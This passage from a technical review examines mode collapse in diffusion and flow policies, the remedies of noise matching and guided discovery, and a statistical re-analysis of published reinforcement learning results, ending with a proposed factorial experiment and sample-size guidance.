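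Zhang and colleagues tested whether the diffusion process itself was the cause. They replaced the trained network with an exact denoiser calculated from the demonstrations, keeping the sampling steps the same. The exact denoiser produced both directions about equally often. From 256 initial noise samples, its outputs matched 174 different demonstrated action sequences, while the trained networks' outputs matched only 2.6 on average. Training had therefore made the networks insensitive to most of the differences in the initial noise.

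A one-dimensional example shows what a denoiser has to learn. Suppose the clean action is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the noisy action is $x=c\,a+d\,\varepsilon$ with $c^2+d^2=1$. The best prediction of the clean action is

$$\mathbb{E}[a\,|\,x] = \tanh\!\big(c\,x/d^2\big).$$

With a lot of noise ($c=0.1$), this curve has a slope of only 0.1 around zero, so the denoiser should predict close to the average. With little noise ($c=0.9$), the slope is 4.7, so the denoiser should separate the two actions sharply. If a trained network's curve stays too flat, a small bias can send nearly every sample to the same side.

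Zhang and colleagues measured this response at the noise level where the two directions begin to separate. As the noisy input moved from one mode towards the other, the exact denoiser's prediction changed by 4.29 units, but the trained networks' predictions changed by only 0.24. They attribute the weak response to the usual training procedure, which pairs each action with independent noise. Both modes then produce similar noisy inputs, so the network has difficulty learning where to separate them.

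The remedy changes only how noise samples are paired with actions. Within each training batch, an algorithm chooses the pairs that make the total distance between partners as small as possible. Actions from the same mode then tend to receive noise from the same region, even though no labels identify the modes. The table compares the two ways of pairing. Its last two columns show how much of the target area the block covers for Push-T, and the success rate for the other tasks.

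| Task | Favourite mode, independent noise | Favourite mode, matched noise | Performance, independent noise | Performance, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stacking blocks | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Placing bread | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Fruit to plate (real robot) | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can to bin (real robot) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

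Matching preserved both modes in the simulated tasks with little loss of performance. Each real-robot result comes from a single training run, so the drops in success are uncertain. In two further tasks with four modes each, the standard policy never used one of the four. Matching restored the missing mode to 16% of attempts in one task and 11% in the other. In the second task, the restored mode succeeded only 40% of the time, and overall success fell from 87% to 73%.

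The timing of matching also mattered on Push-T. Zhang and colleagues got the best combination of balance and performance by introducing it after 50 rounds of ordinary training. Using it from the start reduced coverage to 90%, and when they waited until round 100, the policy still took the more common direction in 77% of attempts. The standard policy therefore lost its second mode gradually, and matching was less effective once much of that mode was gone.

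These experiments give reason to doubt that an expressive policy class will preserve the modes in its training data. They concern imitation, where no entropy term rewards variety. But some reinforcement learning methods also repeatedly train a flow or diffusion network to reproduce improved actions, and this fitting step could lose modes even when the critic and the entropy term are accurate.

### Searching for missing modes

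Noise matching can preserve modes that appear in the demonstrations but cannot add new ones. In *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies*, Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv (2026) address this limitation by deliberately searching for unusual behaviour. They argue that reinforcement learning tends to refine what a pretrained policy already does unless the designer adds rewards for new goals.

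Their method repeats a cycle:

1. It steers the diffusion policy towards action sequences that the policy considers unlikely but not absurd.
2. It tries variations of these sequences in a simulator and adjusts them until some succeed.
3. It adds the successful ones to the demonstrations and retrains the policy.

Steering is much more efficient than waiting for rare samples to appear. Across eight robot tasks, 59% of the steered samples fell in the intended range of rarity, compared with 5% of ordinary samples, and none were more extreme than intended.

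Yu and colleagues tested the full cycle on the task with two equally good turns, using demonstrations of right turns only. The retrained policy also assigned probability to left turns. Its network could represent both turns from the start, so the obstacle was a lack of successful left turns to learn from.

The method also found new ways to grasp objects and uncommon orders in which to complete kitchen tasks, and a real robot successfully replayed some of the movements. These discoveries depended on a simulator and a reliable test of success. Unlike an entropy term, the method does not need the new behaviour to lie near actions the policy already samples often.

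## What these experiments can and cannot show

Keeping several modes is worthwhile only if it helps the agent with something else. Tang and Agrawal tested one possible benefit, that it helps the agent adapt to a narrower task later. The idea comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*.

In the experiment, a simulated four-legged robot first trained for two million steps with a reward for speed in any direction. Walls then confined it to a wide or a narrow hallway, where it trained for another million steps. A robot that had learned to run in only one direction might have to unlearn it, whereas one that had learned to run in many might already be able to run along the hallway. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over five training runs with different random seeds.

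| Hallway | Blackbox policy | DDPG | Soft Q-learning | No pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 4306 ± 571 | 3677 ± 472 | 3624 ± 312 | 522 ± 111 |
| Narrow | 3752 ± 408 | 2866 ± 248 | 3026 ± 352 | 3023 ± 280 |

Tang and Agrawal write that the blackbox policy won by "statistically significant margins" in both hallways, but they don't name a test.

### Testing the margins

Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that both methods vary equally between runs. It needs only the averages, standard deviations and number of runs, so we can apply it to the published figures. The calculation below is not Tang and Agrawal's.

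Take the blackbox policy and DDPG in the wide hallway. Their averages differ by 629, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{571^2}{5}+\frac{472^2}{5}} \approx 331 .$$

The test statistic is the ratio $t = 629/331 \approx 1.90$. How unusual this is depends on the degrees of freedom,

$$\nu = \frac{\big(571^2/5+472^2/5\big)^2}{\tfrac14\big(571^2/5\big)^2+\tfrac14\big(472^2/5\big)^2} \approx 7.7 .$$

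With 7.7 degrees of freedom, two equally good methods would give a ratio at least this far from zero about 10% of the time, so $p\approx0.10$. The other five comparisons follow the same steps.

| Blackbox policy against | Difference | $t$ | $\nu$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, wide | 629 | 1.90 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| Soft Q-learning, wide | 682 | 2.34 | 6.2 | 0.06 |
| No pre-training, wide | 3784 | 14.5 | 4.3 | below 0.001 |
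| DDPG, narrow | 886 | 4.15 | 6.6 | 0.005 |
| Soft Q-learning, narrow | 726 | 3.01 | 7.8 | 0.017 |
| No pre-training, narrow | 729 | 3.29 | 7.1 | 0.013 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the claim of significance holds in the narrow hallway, but in the wide one it holds only against the agent with no pre-training. If the published standard deviations were calculated by dividing by five instead of four, as some software does by default, the two doubtful $p$-values rise to 0.13 and 0.08, while those for the narrow hallway stay below 0.05.

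Making six comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. If no method were better than another and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 26% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0083 here. Only the wide-hallway win over no pre-training and the narrow-hallway win over DDPG pass that threshold. Controlling the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false positives among the declared wins, is less strict and keeps all four wins.

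A claim that the blackbox policy beat all three alternatives in one hallway holds only if every comparison holds, so it needs no correction for making three comparisons. It does need a correction for choosing between two hallways, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.025. The narrow-hallway results meet that threshold.

The wide-hallway results neither establish an advantage over DDPG nor rule one out, since a 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from about −140 to 1,400. In a similar case, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one with noise in its actions and the other in its network's weights. With five runs each, the averages were 3523 and 4905, and $p$ was 0.10. With ten runs each, they were 3690 and 5323, and $p$ fell to 0.0037.

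Five runs can also suggest a difference where none exists. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs of the same DDPG program with the same settings and got $p=0.031$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of a single TRPO configuration into two groups and found a difference with $p=0.0016$.

### What else differed between the agents

Even a clear gain in the hallway would not show that diversity caused it, because the agents differed in other ways. DDPG usually explores by adding noise to its actions, whereas the blackbox policy has noisy weights, dropout and layer normalisation. Of the three agents, only soft Q-learning has a critic that counts future entropy.

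The source of the noise can matter a great deal. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) changed only how DDPG explored. They perturbed the network's weights at the start of each episode and held them fixed until it ended, so the agent tried a consistent variation on its usual behaviour. On HalfCheetah, agents with ordinary action noise, or none, soon settled on flipping onto their backs and wriggling forward. The agent with noisy weights began the same way but found a better gait. Plappert and colleagues evaluated the agents without noise, so this gain came from better exploration and not from a final policy with several modes. The blackbox policy differs in drawing new weights for every action, but a DDPG agent with noisy weights would still have been a useful fourth agent to compare in the hallway.

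The soft Q-learning results are hard to reconcile with the diversity explanation. The algorithm is designed to learn many ways of running, yet it did no better than deterministic DDPG in the wide hallway. In the narrow hallway it scored 3026, almost the same as an agent with no pre-training. Either its sampler failed to learn varied directions or variety contributed little. We can't tell which, because Tang and Agrawal plot the routes of the blackbox and DDPG agents after pre-training but not those of soft Q-learning.

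They suggest that DDPG did worse than no pre-training in the narrow hallway because the robot first had to unlearn its direction. The difference is only 157, with $p\approx0.38$ by the same test. If the explanation is right, some DDPG agents should already face along the hallway by luck, and their returns should vary widely. But DDPG's standard deviation there, 248, was the smallest of the four. That could happen if almost every learned direction hits a wall, or if a million steps are enough to erase the differences. Comparing each agent's direction before fine-tuning with its return afterwards would test the explanation.

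Tuning is another difference. Tang and Agrawal list three entropy coefficients for their multi-modal tasks, two learning rates and three good values for the initial weight noise, which allow 18 combinations. They don't describe how they tuned the competing methods in the hallway. If a researcher tried 18 equally good settings with five runs each and reported the best average, it would exceed the true average by about 0.8 standard deviations. Given how much the blackbox policy's scores vary in the wide hallway, that is about 460 points, nearly as large as the margin over DDPG. There is no evidence that Tang and Agrawal selected their results this way.

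Changing one hyperparameter can reverse the ranking of algorithms. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three algorithms on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. All three then scored higher than an algorithm that had been ahead of them.

A further problem with the benchmark scores is that Tang and Agrawal read several of them off graphs in other papers. The DDPG, soft Q-learning and TRPO scores in their main table come from the soft actor-critic paper. Different papers may use different code and different rules for scoring an agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that the scoring rule changed which of two algorithms scored higher on Atari games. CURL had appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER, but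 CURL's score was based on maximum performance instead of performance at the end of training. When both were scored by the same rule, DER scored much higher.

Later comparisons often changed the whole algorithm along with the entropy term. Sanokowski and colleagues avoided this by comparing diffusion versions of PPO with and without entropy. They found a slight average gain, but this may understate the value of entropy because they used a fixed coefficient. In their other methods, which tuned the coefficient automatically, it differed by several orders of magnitude between tasks.

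### Evidence from plotted routes

Several claims about multi-modality rest on plots of routes or sampled actions from a trained agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes demonstrations, which show what a system can do, from scientific studies, which test a hypothesis while controlling for other explanations. A plot of routes is a demonstration, so a plot of one agent running in four directions shows that the method can produce such an agent.

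A plot of one training run that kept several modes doesn't show how often the method does so. If each run had only a 20% chance of keeping several modes, a researcher who trained five agents would still have a 67% chance of getting at least one to plot. Even if all five kept several modes, the evidence would be limited. When all $n$ runs succeed, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about $n/(n+3.84)$, which is 57% for five runs, 84% for twenty and 93% for fifty. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses this interval for a different kind of success, with fifty runs of each variant.

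A plot can also look the same whether ten agents each learned a different direction or one agent uses ten directions. In their caption, Tang and Agrawal attribute the hallway robot's routes to different random seeds, but they don't specify whether the seeds were used in training or only to sample actions. Reporting how often each agent uses each mode would resolve this. An average over agents isn't enough, because it would be 50/50 even if half the agents always went left and the other half always went right.

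A plot also cannot show that having several modes makes an agent robust. An agent that takes varied routes usually also has higher entropy and has visited more states in training, and its policy may be smoother. Any of these differences could help it cope with a disturbance. To find out which one matters, an experimenter has to change one while holding the others fixed.

### A design that would separate the causes

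The causes in dispute are the policy class, the amount of entropy and whether the agent counts future entropy. A factorial experiment tests every combination of these. Three policy classes would be informative:

- a Gaussian with independent action components
- a Gaussian with correlated components, which is more flexible but still has one peak
- a flow policy, which can have several peaks

All three classes have exact densities, so the experimenter can compute their entropy in the same way. A blackbox or diffusion policy would add error from estimating the entropy. For each class, the experimenter would train agents with $\beta=0$ and with at least two positive values, using both the bonus and the full objective. The bonus and the full objective would differ only by an entropy term in the critic's target. They are identical at $\beta=0$, so three values of $\beta$ give five ways of training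 each class and 15 combinations in all.

Tang and Agrawal's central claim is about an interaction, since they expect entropy to help an expressive policy more than a simple one. Suppose that after a disturbance the success rate of Gaussian agents rises from 40% without entropy to 50% with it, and that of flow agents from 45% to 80%. The interaction is

$$(80-45)-(50-40) = 25 \text{ percentage points}.$$

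Their view predicts a positive interaction, with the bonus performing about as well as the full objective. If the full objective clearly outperformed the bonus, the maximum-entropy school would be right that future entropy matters. The sceptics would be right if a Gaussian policy with $\beta=0$ performed as well as every alternative.

For a fair comparison, each policy class should have about the same number of parameters and the same tuning budget. Larger Gaussian networks did worse in the TRPO experiments, so the Gaussian should also be allowed a smaller network if that works better. Patterson and colleagues recommend first choosing the settings, using several runs of each, and then running the comparison with the chosen settings. Using new random seeds for the comparison removes the bias from choosing settings that scored well partly by luck.

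The agents should train without disturbances, unlike in the 2018 noisy-observation test. The experimenter would then freeze them and test them all with the same altered masses, obstacles and observation noise, at several strengths including zero. Testing each agent both with sampled actions and with its most likely action would also show whether its robustness depends on acting randomly or on where it has learned to go.

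The goals should include near-ties as well as exact ties, so that an experimenter can gradually widen the gap in value between two options and compare each agent's choices with the Boltzmann policy's. If the choices match, the agent is weighing reward against entropy as the theory predicts. An agent that always takes the same option when the values are equal has lost a mode in training. For agents trained on the full objective, the experimenter must measure the gap as a difference in soft value.

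The last part of the design removes modes without changing entropy. A trained flow policy might have two equal, narrow peaks, one for going left round an obstacle and one for going right. The experimenter can make the agent always go left by redrawing any action sampled from the right-hand peak. This lowers the entropy by $\log 2\approx0.69$. Doubling the width of the remaining peak along one action component restores the entropy, as does widening it by about 9% along each of eight components. A wider peak may reduce the reward, so the experimenter should check that the original and modified policies still earn about the same reward without a disturbance.

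The test should record each obstacle position separately, because an average over positions would miss the benefit of a second mode. Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left or the right route and the agent has one attempt. The two-peak version succeeds half the time in either case. The one-peak version always fails if the left is blocked and always succeeds if the right is blocked, so it also succeeds half the time on average. The second mode helps only in the worst case, where it raises the success rate from 0% to 50%, or when the agent can try again.

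### How many runs and which intervals

The number of training runs depends on how large the effect is compared with the spread between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 0.05 level, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this calculation to a typical spread of 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs about 99.

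Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reach similar figures by simulation. They recommend about 20 runs to detect a difference of one standard deviation and about 100 to detect half of one. With five runs per method, Welch's test detected a difference of one standard deviation only 27% of the time and a difference of two 77% of the time. The wide-hallway advantage over DDPG is about 1.2 standard deviations. If that were its true size, about 12 runs per method would be enough to detect it.

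Fewer runs are enough to detect a very large effect. On Push-T, the diffusion policy of Sanokowski and colleagues succeeded in 98.3 ± 0.4% of attempts and the Gaussian policy in 84.5 ± 1.6%, over three training runs each. The gap is nearly twelve standard deviations, with $p$ below 0.005 on Welch's test. They also found a switch in direction near one starting angle, but this result is less secure because the confidence intervals come from a single training run and measure only variation between test episodes. More episodes would narrow those intervals but would not show whether a newly trained agent would behave the same way.

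Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per combination as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because its estimate combines the errors of four averages instead of two. An interaction of one standard deviation therefore requires about 32 runs in each of four combinations. Running all 15 combinations that often would take 480 training runs per task, so an experimenter might begin with two policy classes and one positive value of $\beta$.

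These calculations need an estimate of $\sigma$, and an estimate from a small pilot study can be badly wrong. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, a plausible underestimate from five pilot runs reduced the recommended number of runs from 17 to 7. The paper advises at least 20 pilot runs, and then somewhat more runs than the formula gives. *CRAX* illustrates the danger of stopping early. Its 95% intervals narrowed from about 90% of the average score with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty, because the first three happened to give similar scores. On the hardest tasks, where agents occasionally failed to learn, the interval was still about 30% of the average score after twenty runs.

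For a single task, an interval based on Welch's test is safer than the main alternative, the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs to estimate how much their average could vary. Five runs represent all possible runs poorly, so the bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow. In 2018, Colas and colleagues advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and in 2019 they raised the minimum to 50. They also suggest a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01, because returns often don't follow a bell curve. In the hallway experiment, only the two results that pass Bonferroni's correction would meet that threshold.

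Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, but for averages over many tasks. Their version resamples the runs within each task and then combines the tasks, so with 26 games and ten runs each it draws on 260 scores. Its intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per task. They prefer intervals to significance tests, which reduce a result to a yes or no. They also recommend reporting the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. It needs far fewer runs than the median, which took 50 to 100 runs to estimate precisely on their Atari benchmark.

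The interquartile mean is less suitable for robustness because it drops the lowest quarter of runs, which may contain the agents that broke down. A better choice is a curve they also recommend, which shows the fraction of runs that scored above each level. They also propose the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another. If returns in the hallway follow bell curves with the published averages and spreads, a blackbox run would beat a DDPG run about 80% of the time in the wide hallway and 97% of the time in the narrow one.
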